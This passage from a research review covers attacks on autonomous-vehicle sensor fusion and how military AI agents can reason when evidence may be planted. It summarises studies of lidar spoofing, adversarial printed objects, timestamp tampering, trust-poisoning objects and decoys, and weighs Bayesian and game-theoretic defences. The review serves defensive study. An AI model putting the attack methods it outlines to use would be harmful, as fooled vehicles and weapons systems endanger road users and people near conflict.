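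In a physical test, Hallyburton and colleagues placed a spoofing device behind a car and moved the false points toward and away from it. They have not fully demonstrated the attack with both the device and the car in motion. The test used a VLP-16 lidar, which is unusually easy to spoof. In the simulations, the randomly placed points typically varied by about 10 centimetres in distance, whereas the random timing of many newer lidars would scatter false points by metres.

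### One printed object

Cao and colleagues attacked the camera and the lidar together by changing an object's shape, which affects both the image and the laser returns. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how each sensor would record it. They then used gradients to move points on its surface until neither sensor's software detected it. An attack counted as successful only if both programs missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it.

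The tests covered four pairings of lidar and camera models from Apollo and Autoware.AI, with the object placed digitally 7 metres ahead in 100 recorded road scenes. The software detected the ordinary cone, bench and child's toy car in every scene, but it missed the altered cone and bench every time and the altered toy car at least 91% of the time. Moving the cone's surface points by an average of about 3.3 centimetres was enough to hide it, while random changes of similar size hid it only 8% of the time. The attack assumes full knowledge of the models, but objects designed for one pairing also worked against another about 75% of the time.

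Cao and colleagues 3D-printed the cone at less than a sixth of full size and tested it with a phone camera and a real lidar. Both sensors' software missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while an ordinary cone went undetected at only one. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one every time. The researchers did not drive a real autonomous car at the cone or test systems in which a network performs the fusion. With the best defence they tried, a filter that smooths the data, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time.

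Adding radar does not rule out this kind of attack. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe a 2024 attack by Zhu and others that used adversarial objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Foil and other reflective materials can mislead the radar, while the object's shape and appearance affect the camera and lidar.

Of the 48 studies in an April 2026 review, only seven attacked sensor fusion, and some of those interfered with just one sensor. Sixteen proposed defences against attacks on several sensors or on fusion, but they often did not test whether the fusion could stop the attack in question. Coordinated experiments need expensive equipment, and manufacturers seldom disclose how their fusion works. Li and colleagues similarly list the fragility of fusion among the overlooked problems in robot and vehicle safety.

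The review also proposes its own combined attack, in which an infrared laser makes a false pedestrian appear to the camera while spoofed points make one appear to the lidar. Khan and colleagues only simulated this, by pasting a pedestrian into an image and adding matching points to a scan. The detection software, PointPillars, reported the pedestrian with a score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car. The review itself describes PointPillars as a lidar detector, so the result shows that false lidar points can fool such a detector, but not that the pasted image helped to fool a fusion system.

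### Relying mostly on one sensor

A fusion network can receive two kinds of data and still depend mostly on one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five algorithms that combine camera and radar data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. They applied eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images and three to the radar points, disturbing one sensor at a time. Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded both tasks, even though the radar data were intact. Radar disturbances did less harm, especially to object detection.

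Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to these networks' heavy reliance on the detailed camera image. The networks also filter the sparse radar points and give them less weight. Training for accuracy probably encourages this, because the camera is usually right. An attacker who blurs the camera image therefore gains more than one would expect from the number of sensors.

The disturbances were simulated. They included ordinary blur, like that from dirt on a lens, and the motion blur that sound can cause in a stabilised camera. They did not use the models' gradients, so a tailored attack could do more damage. The greater resistance to radar disturbances may also be due to the three kinds chosen. The study did not test attacks on both sensors at once.

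### Genuine measurements from the wrong moment

Fusion also depends on matching measurements taken at the same time. Cameras and lidars record at different rates, so each attaches a timestamp t to its data. The software typically pairs the camera frame and lidar scan with the closest timestamps and accepts the pair if

|t_camera − t_lidar| ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance such as 0.1 seconds. The software cannot see when the sensors actually took the measurements. If an attacker gives an old scan a fresh timestamp, the pair passes, even though each sensor recorded a different moment. A car approaching at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in a tenth of a second.

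In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) delayed one sensor's data in recorded drives and measured the average precision of two fusion models. The table shows the effect of delaying the lidar data by one frame.

| Model and object | No delay | Lidar one frame late |
|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
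| MVXNet, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

The fall from 84.1 to 9.7 is a loss of 88.5%. A detection also counts as wrong if its box is too far from the car's current position, and the delay shifts boxes toward old positions, so the loss does not mean that the model missed nearly all the cars. Delaying the camera hardly affected MVXNet and reduced BEVFusion's precision for cars by only 7.4%. A model that tracks cars over time depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay reduced its tracking accuracy by 73%.

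To change timestamps, the attacker must get into the car's internal network, perhaps through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment system or a compromised supplier. One method is to connect a device that signals that it has the best clock, so that the other computers set their time by it. Shahriar and colleagues demonstrated this on a network of four small computers. They also replayed old lidar scans to the Autoware driving system in a simulator, and the car collided head-on with a truck it had not detected. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They have not tried the attack on a real car.

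### Turning vehicles against one another

Vehicles can share what they detect, so a car can be alerted to a pedestrian that a truck is hiding from its own sensors. This also lets a compromised vehicle send false data to the others, so many defences compare the reports and give less weight to any vehicle whose reports conflict with the rest.

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, TrustFlip, that uses this defence to discredit a vehicle whose data are genuine. The attack relies on a physical object that lidar software detects from some directions but misses from others. One design is a hollow frame with parallel panels. Laser beams pass between the panels from one side but hit them from another. The targeted vehicle accurately reports that its software found nothing, while the vehicles around it report an object.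 The defence then classifies the targeted vehicle as faulty or malicious and discounts its data, including data about things that only it can detect.

The attacker needs full knowledge of the detection and defence software to design the object, but does not break into any vehicle or send false messages. In tests on two collections of driving data, the defences flagged or suppressed the targeted vehicle in up to 88% of scenarios. The drop in average precision matters more for safety. It was up to 6 percentage points, rising to 13 when the attacker could choose the situation. Scans of full-size prototypes confirmed that the objects produce different lidar readings from different sides.

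A majority vote does not help, because the attack breaks the assumption that uncorrupted sensors agree. Liu and colleagues propose that each vehicle first run the defence on its own data and mark any doubtful regions, which the group then ignores when judging trust. This cut the attack's success by 35% to 100%. They still see a dilemma, because a defence sensitive enough to catch subtle deception will also react to differences in viewpoint.

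Networks of simple sensors face a similar problem when some of the sensors really are corrupt. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives an example in which 20 sensors have to decide which of two states they are observing. They repeatedly average their readings with their neighbours' until they all hold the same value. The true readings average −2.5, and a value below zero indicates the correct state. If an attacker adds 27 to each of two sensors' readings, the average rises by 2 × 27/20 = 2.7, to 0.2, and the whole network chooses the wrong state.

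The network can discard extreme readings, but the attacker can then make smaller changes that stay within the limit. A stricter limit also discards more genuine readings. Kallas treats this as a game between the two sides. In examples with a weaker signal, each side does best by choosing at random among several settings, because the other side could exploit a fixed choice. When the share of corrupted sensors doubles from 10% to 20%, the attacker's expected payoff rises about sixfold, from 0.018 to 0.110.

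### Checks based on physics and time

A system can also check whether its measurements are physically possible. CARLO, a defence against lidar spoofing, relies on the fact that laser beams do not pass through a solid car. If many lidar points lie behind a reported car, where it should block the beams, the car is probably false. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt this defence, false cars placed close ahead succeeded much less often. At 30 metres it hardly helped, because a distant car blocks fewer beams and a false one is harder to tell from a real one. An attacker could make a false car appear far away and then move it closer, so that the system would already be tracking it, and perhaps braking, before CARLO could reject it.

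An attacker can use the same check to hide a real car. False points added behind the car make beams appear to pass through it, so CARLO rejects the car. With at most 200 false points, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against cars 50 metres away.

Another defence, LIFE, compares objects and finer details in the camera and lidar data. Its developers reported that it detects crude spoofing well, but the frustum attack is designed to keep the two sensors' data consistent. The altered cone is even harder to detect by comparison, because the software for both sensors misses it, leaving no mismatch to find.

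Checking how objects move over time can expose one that jumps, changes speed impossibly or moves unlike others of its kind. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a replayed lidar scan can pass such checks, because it shows a real scene in which everything moves plausibly. They suggest comparing the scan with the car's own motion sensors and wheel speeds, and protecting timestamps with digital signatures and serial numbers.

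They also trained a detector to detect when camera and lidar data stop matching over three successive pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets against a constant delay, but 0.92 and 0.88 against random delays, which look more like ordinary timing errors. They trained it on normal data from the same datasets they used to test it, and no attacker tried to evade it.

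### Acting on a disagreement

When sensors disagree, averaging their readings is often a mistake. If one sensor puts a car at 20 metres and another at 60, the average is 40, where neither sensor found anything. The system should instead consider both possibilities and look for evidence of which is right. Against the frustum attack, for example, a second camera mounted some distance from the first could provide an estimate of the real car's range that conflicts with the false points.

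While a disagreement between sensors is unresolved, Shahriar and colleagues suggest slowing down, leaving more space or reducing the car's autonomy. Slowing down is effective because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that needs 20 metres to stop at 60 km/h needs only about 5 at 30 km/h, and it also gains time to take more measurements. But making an emergency stop at every disagreement would be dangerous because the car behind might hit the stopping car. It would also let an attacker block a road just by causing disagreements.

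Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately and relying less on one that is badly degraded. TrustFlip is a reason not to base that estimate only on agreement with the other sensors. Direct signs of interference, such as a flood of laser pulses or a clock that jumps backwards, are better grounds for distrusting a sensor. Without such signs, a military AI system could report the disagreement to its users and request another observation from a different direction before anyone acts on either reading.

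## How should an agent reason when its evidence may have been planted?

An inflatable tank can deceive an agent whose classifier makes no mistakes. The camera records the decoy accurately, and the classifier gives it the label that fits its appearance. Hardening the classifier does not help, because nobody has altered the image. Comparing sensors helps only if the decoy differs from a real tank in something that one of them measures. The agent makes its error when it infers "there is a tank here" from "this looks like a tank". To avoid this, it has to consider how its evidence came about, including whether an enemy may have planted it.

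### Adding the decoy to the calculation

Suppose that a vehicle is present at a certain spot with probability 0.2. A camera and its classifier report a vehicle 90% of the time if one is present and 5% of the time if not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a vehicle after a report is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose that when no vehicle is present, the enemy puts a decoy there 30% of the time, and that the decoy triggers reports as often as a real vehicle does. The spot then holds a vehicle with probability 0.2, a decoy with probability 0.24, and nothing with probability 0.56. After a report, the probability of a vehicle is

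0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.424 ≈ 0.42.

The camera works as well as before, but a decoy is now the likelier explanation, at 51%.

A second camera of the same kind adds little. If it also reports a vehicle, and its errors are independent of the first camera's given what is at the spot, the probability of a vehicle rises only to 45%. An agent that had left decoys out of its calculation would now be 99% sure. Even a hundred cameras could not raise the correct probability above 45.5%, because extra cameras only help rule out that the spot is empty and cannot distinguish a vehicle from a decoy.

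A thermal sensor can distinguish a vehicle from a decoy. Suppose it has the same 90% and 5% rates as the camera, but a decoy triggers it only 10% of the time. If both sensors report a vehicle, the probability that one is there is 88%. The thermal report is nine times as likely from a vehicle as from a decoy, whereas the camera report is equally likely from either.

The table shows how the result depends on the decoy rate. Each figure is the probability that a vehicle is present after all the listed sensors have reported one.

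| Spots without a vehicle that hold a decoy | One camera | Two cameras | Camera and thermal sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| 15% | 56% | 62% | 93% |
| 30% | 42% | 45% | 88% |
| 60% | 29% | 29% | 79% |

The thermal sensor also makes a wrong guess about the decoy rate less harmful. If the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 60%, the answer varies by 27 percentage points with one camera and by 14 with the camera and thermal sensor together.

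None of this works unless suspicion changes what the agent believes. OpenAI's o3 noticed the artefacts in an altered picture but did not change its belief.

### Working out what the enemy would want to fake

Someone has to think of the decoy before doing the calculation. Kott worked on that problem at DARPA, the US defence research agency, more than a decade before he called for an interpreter "mindful of deception". *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) divides adversarial reasoning into three themes: recognising the opponent's intent and plans; discovering deception, since a capable opponent will hide those plans and plant false evidence; and forming a strategy that allows for the opponent's countermoves.

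These tasks depend on one another because planted evidence can mislead the agent about the enemy's intent, while a good guess about intent suggests where deception would help the enemy. Kott and Ownby propose asking which hypothesis would benefit the enemy most if the agent accepted it. If vehicles appear on a northern road while the most valuable target lies to the south, the enemy would benefit from faking an attack from the north. The agent can also ask what each enemy plan depends on. For example, a river crossing needs bridging equipment, so an enemy planning one has a strong reason to hide that equipment. The agent can also compare its earlier expectations with the current evidence and look for unexplained differences.

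A system can seem alert to the enemy without reasoning about deception. Kott had earlier helped build CADET, a program that turned a commander's outline into a detailed battle plan. Nine officers graded CADET's plans and human ones without knowing which were which, and gave them average scores of 4.2 and 4.4 out of 10, respectively. Kott and Ownby report that the judges never found that CADET paid too little attention to the adversary. But CADET only looked up a standard enemy reaction to each planned action and then a standard response to that reaction. It did not look ahead or reason about deception.

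### Keeping several explanations alive

DARPA's next attempt was RAID, a programme that ran from 2004 to 2008 and dealt with infantry fighting guerrillas in a city. Its deception module kept a set of hypotheses about the location and strength of enemy forces. It scored each hypothesis on how well it fitted the observations and on signs that the enemy was hiding or misleading. The score also took account of what the enemy would have to give up to carry out a deception and what it would gain if the deception worked. This approach is called hypothesis-driven fusion, and it keeps an unlikely explanation under consideration until later evidence supports it or rules it out. An exact calculation would have been too slow during a battle, so the software used approximations.

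*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. Commanders fought pairs of simulated battles against a team of human players, one with RAID's advice and one with the advice of four experienced staff. Both sides could see all the forces, so the only deceptions left were feints. The enemy players attempted nine, of which RAID identified four and the human staff three. That difference is too small to mean anything, as Ownby and Kott acknowledge. They do not say how often either mistook a genuine move for a feint, which matters because a system that called every move a feint would have caught all nine.

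RAID's side scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs of battles. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. The paper puts the statistical significance of this difference at 81%, below the usual 95%. RAID also predicted movements and recommended actions, so even a clear win would not have shown that its reasoning about deception was responsible.

Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describe later experiments in which the commander knew the positions of only about 20% of the enemy forces at the start of the battle. To measure the accuracy of an estimate, they drew circles around the estimated positions and enlarged the circles until they contained half of the true positions. A radius of 76 metres was enough for 60% of RAID's estimates, while the human staff needed 115 metres to reach the same share. A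 radius of 50 metres was enough for 33.9% of RAID's estimates and 9.6% of the staff's.

This is better evidence, but the measure ignores the half of the enemy's positions that an estimate gets most wrong, which could include the best-hidden units. Kott and Milks concede that counting 60% of the positions instead of half could lead to significantly different conclusions.

RAID was compared with human experts because the size of an error depends on the deceiver's skill as well as on the software. The enemy players did not know whether they faced RAID or a human staff. This kept the comparison fair, but it also meant that nobody designed a deception to exploit RAID, so the software never faced what classifier researchers would call an adaptive attack.

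### How much caution is best?

Once the agent has probabilities for its hypotheses, it must choose an action. McEneaney and Singh, in *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making*, compared three ways to choose in a simulated game. Red has four ground vehicles and tries to get at least one to a valuable Blue site by either of two roads. Red can move vehicles by stealth and add decoys. Blue has two armed drones, which need at least two turns to switch roads. At the end, Blue loses 1 point for each surviving Red vehicle and 20 points if Red takes the site.

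The naive method picks the most likely arrangement of Red's forces and acts as if it were certain. The risk-averse method also considers how bad each arrangement would be. It acts on the arrangement i with the highest value of

log q(i) + κV(i),

where q(i) is the arrangement's probability, V(i) is the cost Blue can expect from it, and κ sets the degree of caution. Suppose that an attack on the left has a probability of 0.8 and an expected cost of 5, while an attack on the right has a probability of 0.2 and an expected cost of 8. With κ at 0.4, Blue prepares for the left. With κ at 0.5, it prepares for the right, because the higher cost now outweighs the lower probability.

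In the deception-robust method, Blue assumes that Red can manipulate what Blue believes. Blue works out which beliefs Red could have produced through its choice of moves, stealth and decoys, and how much effort each would have taken. Blue then chooses the action whose worst outcome across those beliefs is least bad.

McEneaney and Singh ran 8,000 simulated games for each setting. The deception-robust method lost the fewest points. The risk-averse method did best with κ between 0.5 and 0.6, where it clearly beat the naive method but not the deception-robust one. At high values of κ, it did worse than the naive method. At those values, Blue ignored its observations and always prepared for the worst arrangement, so Red no longer needed to deceive it.

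The best value of κ depends on the problem, and an agent in the field could not find it by playing thousands of games against its real enemy. The deception-robust method doesn't require choosing κ, but it needs far more computation because the number of possibilities can multiply at every step. For larger problems, McEneaney and Singh think the simpler method may be the practical one.

### The decoy rate depends on the agent's rule

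So far the decoy rate in the camera example has been fixed, but an enemy will choose it according to how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent decides whether to fire a missile after each camera report. The agent gains as much by destroying a vehicle as it loses by wasting a missile, so it should fire if the probability of a vehicle is above 50%. The enemy gains the value of one missile from each wasted shot, and a decoy costs 0.34 of a missile.

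If the agent fires at every report, decoys are well worth placing. A decoy on an empty spot raises the chance of a report there from 5% to 90%, which wastes an extra 0.85 missiles on average, so the enemy puts one on every spot without a vehicle. The probability of a vehicle after a report then falls to 20%, and the agent should stop firing. But once the agent stops, decoys gain the enemy nothing, so the enemy stops using them. The probability of a vehicle after a report then returns to 82%, and the agent should start firing again.

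The game is stable only if each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. The enemy puts decoys on about 21% of the spots without a vehicle, so a reported vehicle has exactly a 50% chance of being real. The agent fires at 40% of reports, so a decoy wastes 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34 missiles on average, which equals what the decoy costs. If decoys cost half as much, the agent would have to cut its firing rate to 20% of reports, but the decoy rate would stay at 21%.

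A sensor that is hard to fool can remove the enemy's reason to use decoys. Suppose the agent fires only when the camera and the thermal sensor both report a vehicle. A decoy now draws fire 9% of the time, so on average it wastes less than 0.09 missiles and is no longer worth its price. The agent can fire at every double report without attracting decoys, but it misses 19% of real vehicles instead of 10%. This works until the enemy can build a heated decoy that fools both sensors and costs less than about 80% of the price of a missile.

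Whether randomising is necessary can depend on how many sensors are corrupt. In one set of Kallas's games between an attacker and a network of 20 sensors, both sides can settle on fixed choices when six or nine sensors are corrupt, but have to randomise when eight are. These games also assume that each side understands the other's options and aims. *Metagames and Hypergames for Deception-Robust Control* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption by using hypergames, in which the players may have different ideas of what game they are playing. Its strategies for defending industrial control systems put a proven limit on what an attacker can gain and do not require the defender to detect the attack.

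### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have long had to reason from evidence that may have been planted. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out an eight-step procedure that Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised for them. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges, row by row, how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits them all equally well has no diagnostic value, however strongly it seems to support the favourite. In the vehicle example, the thermal report helps tell a vehicle from a decoy, but the camera report does not.

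The analyst then tries to disprove explanations rather than confirm them, checks how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and reports the likelihood of every explanation. Finally, the analyst lists future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

If an enemy has planned a deception well, the analyst should not expect to see signs of it, so a lack of signs is no reason to drop the hypothesis before a systematic search. The analyst can rate each piece of evidence by how easily someone could fake it and how much they would gain by doing so. The analyst should also check for expected evidence that is missing. An army about to attack usually moves fuel and ammunition forward, so if nobody has seen this happen, tanks at the border may be for show. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that including such negative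 evidence improved performance.

Software can turn the table into a search plan. *Midway Revisited*, from the research organisation MITRE, combines the procedure with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how hypotheses and observations depend on one another, to rank the observations that a deceiver has to hide and the other side has to uncover. The method also helps distinguish deception of a single source from deception of all sources. The paper shows how the Japanese navy might have used it before the Battle of Midway in 1942, when American deception helped set up an ambush that sank four Japanese carriers. This illustrates the method but does not test it, because whoever built the example knew how the battle ended.

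Tests of the basic procedure on people have been discouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 people to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using background checks and informants of varying reliability. Participants who used the procedure gave probabilities no more consistent than those from participants who used no method. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The participants were members of the public, and the study measured consistency, not accuracy.

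Trained analysts did no better. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports an experiment in which intelligence analysts who used the procedure were less consistent and slightly less accurate than those who did not. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines how the same analysts used their information, and finds that users of the procedure were less likely to take account of the base rate, the equivalent of the 0.2 in the vehicle example. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which users made the same mistake as the agent that becomes 99% sure after two camera reports. The users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was made obvious.

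None of these experiments included an opponent who planted evidence. A machine can also avoid some of the errors, since it can apply Bayes' rule exactly and keep track of seven hypotheses as easily as two, but it still needs a correct list of hypotheses and a correct account of which observations share a cause. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) proposed replacing the procedure's simple ratings with subjective logic, a form of probability that records how much the agent does not know separately from what it believes. This would help the agent distinguish a 50% probability based on ample but balanced evidence from one based on almost no evidence.

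### Choosing what to look at next

An agent that can collect more evidence should look for whatever could change its decision. Suppose one camera has reported a vehicle, the decoy rate is 30%, and the agent will act only if the probability of a vehicle is above 50%. That probability is now 42%. A second camera would raise it to 45% if it also reported a vehicle and lower it to 27% if it did not. The agent would not act in either case, so the second camera is no use for this decision. A thermal sensor would raise the probability to 88% or lower it to 8%, so it could lead the agent to act.

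The best observations are those that are hard for the enemy to fake. A painted outline on tarmac looks like a bomber from above, but a drone flying past at an angle can see that it is flat. An inflatable tank may look right from every side, but it leaves no deep tracks and does not drive away. Each extra property that the agent might check makes a convincing decoy harder to build. This advantage shrinks if the enemy learns which properties the agent checks and can ignore the rest.

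An agent can go further by actively probing, which means doing something that should produce different responses under different hypotheses. A drone that suspects a false satellite signal can turn sharply and compare the reported path with its motion sensors, because an attacker who has to guess the drone's movements may not keep up. A patrol could approach a suspicious vehicle to see whether it moves. But a probe uses time and fuel, may expose the agent to fire, and can reveal what the agent doubts. An enemy can also stage a suspicious scene to draw the agent in, as the umbrella drew in the tracking drones.

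### When to leave the question open

The agent can also decline to decide, or refer the question to a person. A simple rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the loss is 10 for acting against a decoy, 5 for ignoring a real vehicle, and 1 for asking a person. If p is the probability of a vehicle, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) for acting and 5p for ignoring the report. The agent should therefore act only if p is above 0.9, ignore the report if p is below 0.2, and ask a person in between. With a decoy rate of 30%, even matching reports from the camera and the thermal sensor would give only an 88% probability of a vehicle, so the agent would ask a person.

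This works only if the person has something to add. Someone who looks at the same camera image sees the same inflatable tank. The agent should therefore report its competing explanations and what evidence would distinguish them, not just its best guess. People can be fooled too, and the human staff missed six of the nine feints. An enemy can also set out so many ambiguous objects that the reviewers fall behind or begin to approve everything.

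In their NATO workshop report, Kott and colleagues envisage teams of humans and machines in which a human has final authority over decisions with lethal implications. They also suggest a physical barrier between the learning software and the weapons. However, they expect most mobile systems to lose their connections at times, whether by accident or enemy action. A system that refers decisions to a human needs a safe default for when nobody answers. If the default is to hold fire, an enemy can protect its vehicles by jamming the radio link, and if it is to fire, jamming makes decoys more effective.

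### The cost of suspicion

An agent can also lose by doubting genuine evidence. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) cites a study by Barton Whaley, who found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack had reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five of the fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fakes. The recipients were right in one case out of ten, whereas tossing a coin would have been right in about five. Ten cases is a small sample, but it suggests that suspicion may not protect an agent that can't tell real evidence from false.

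Heuer explains that alertness to deception can fail because an analyst who distrusts all the evidence has to rely more on existing assumptions, and the evidence that looks most suspicious is whatever contradicts them. Good deceivers exploit those assumptions. In Whaley's larger set of 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, 79% exploited what the victim already believed. In 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but the offer was genuine. Heuer adds that people probably overestimate how common deception is, because historians write about successful deceptions more often than about false suspicions.

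An interpreting agent would have similar trouble estimating the decoy rate. It learns that something was a decoy only if someone checks, and the best decoys are the least likely to prompt a check, so the agent may count them as vehicles and set the rate too low. But if the army inspects only suspicious objects, a high proportion of those will be decoys, and the agent could set the rate too high. Random inspections would give a fairer estimate, but only of the enemy's past behaviour.

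The enemy can exploit an agent that overestimates how common decoys are. In the missile example, the agent stops firing on the basis of a single camera report once it believes that more than about 21% of the spots without a vehicle hold decoys. An enemy could raise that estimate by leaving some crude decoys where the other side is sure to find them, then drive real vehicles past the camera. It could also make a real vehicle look like a bad decoy, perhaps by fixing false seams and ropes to it. Heuer describes a related trick, in which the enemy provokes several false alarms so that the defender doubts the real one.

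Heuer warns that almost any evidence can fit deception, so an analyst who has assumed it may never find a reason to give it up. In the vehicle example, suppose the thermal sensor has just reported a vehicle, and the agent decides that such a clever enemy must have heated its decoy. If the agent raises the decoy's chance of triggering the sensor from 10% to 90%, the probability of a vehicle drops from 88% to 45%. It could explain away the next sensor's report in the same way. To prevent this, the agent has to estimate a decoy's chance of triggering each sensor before seeing the reports, and change those estimates only for an independent reason, such as the capture of a heated decoy.
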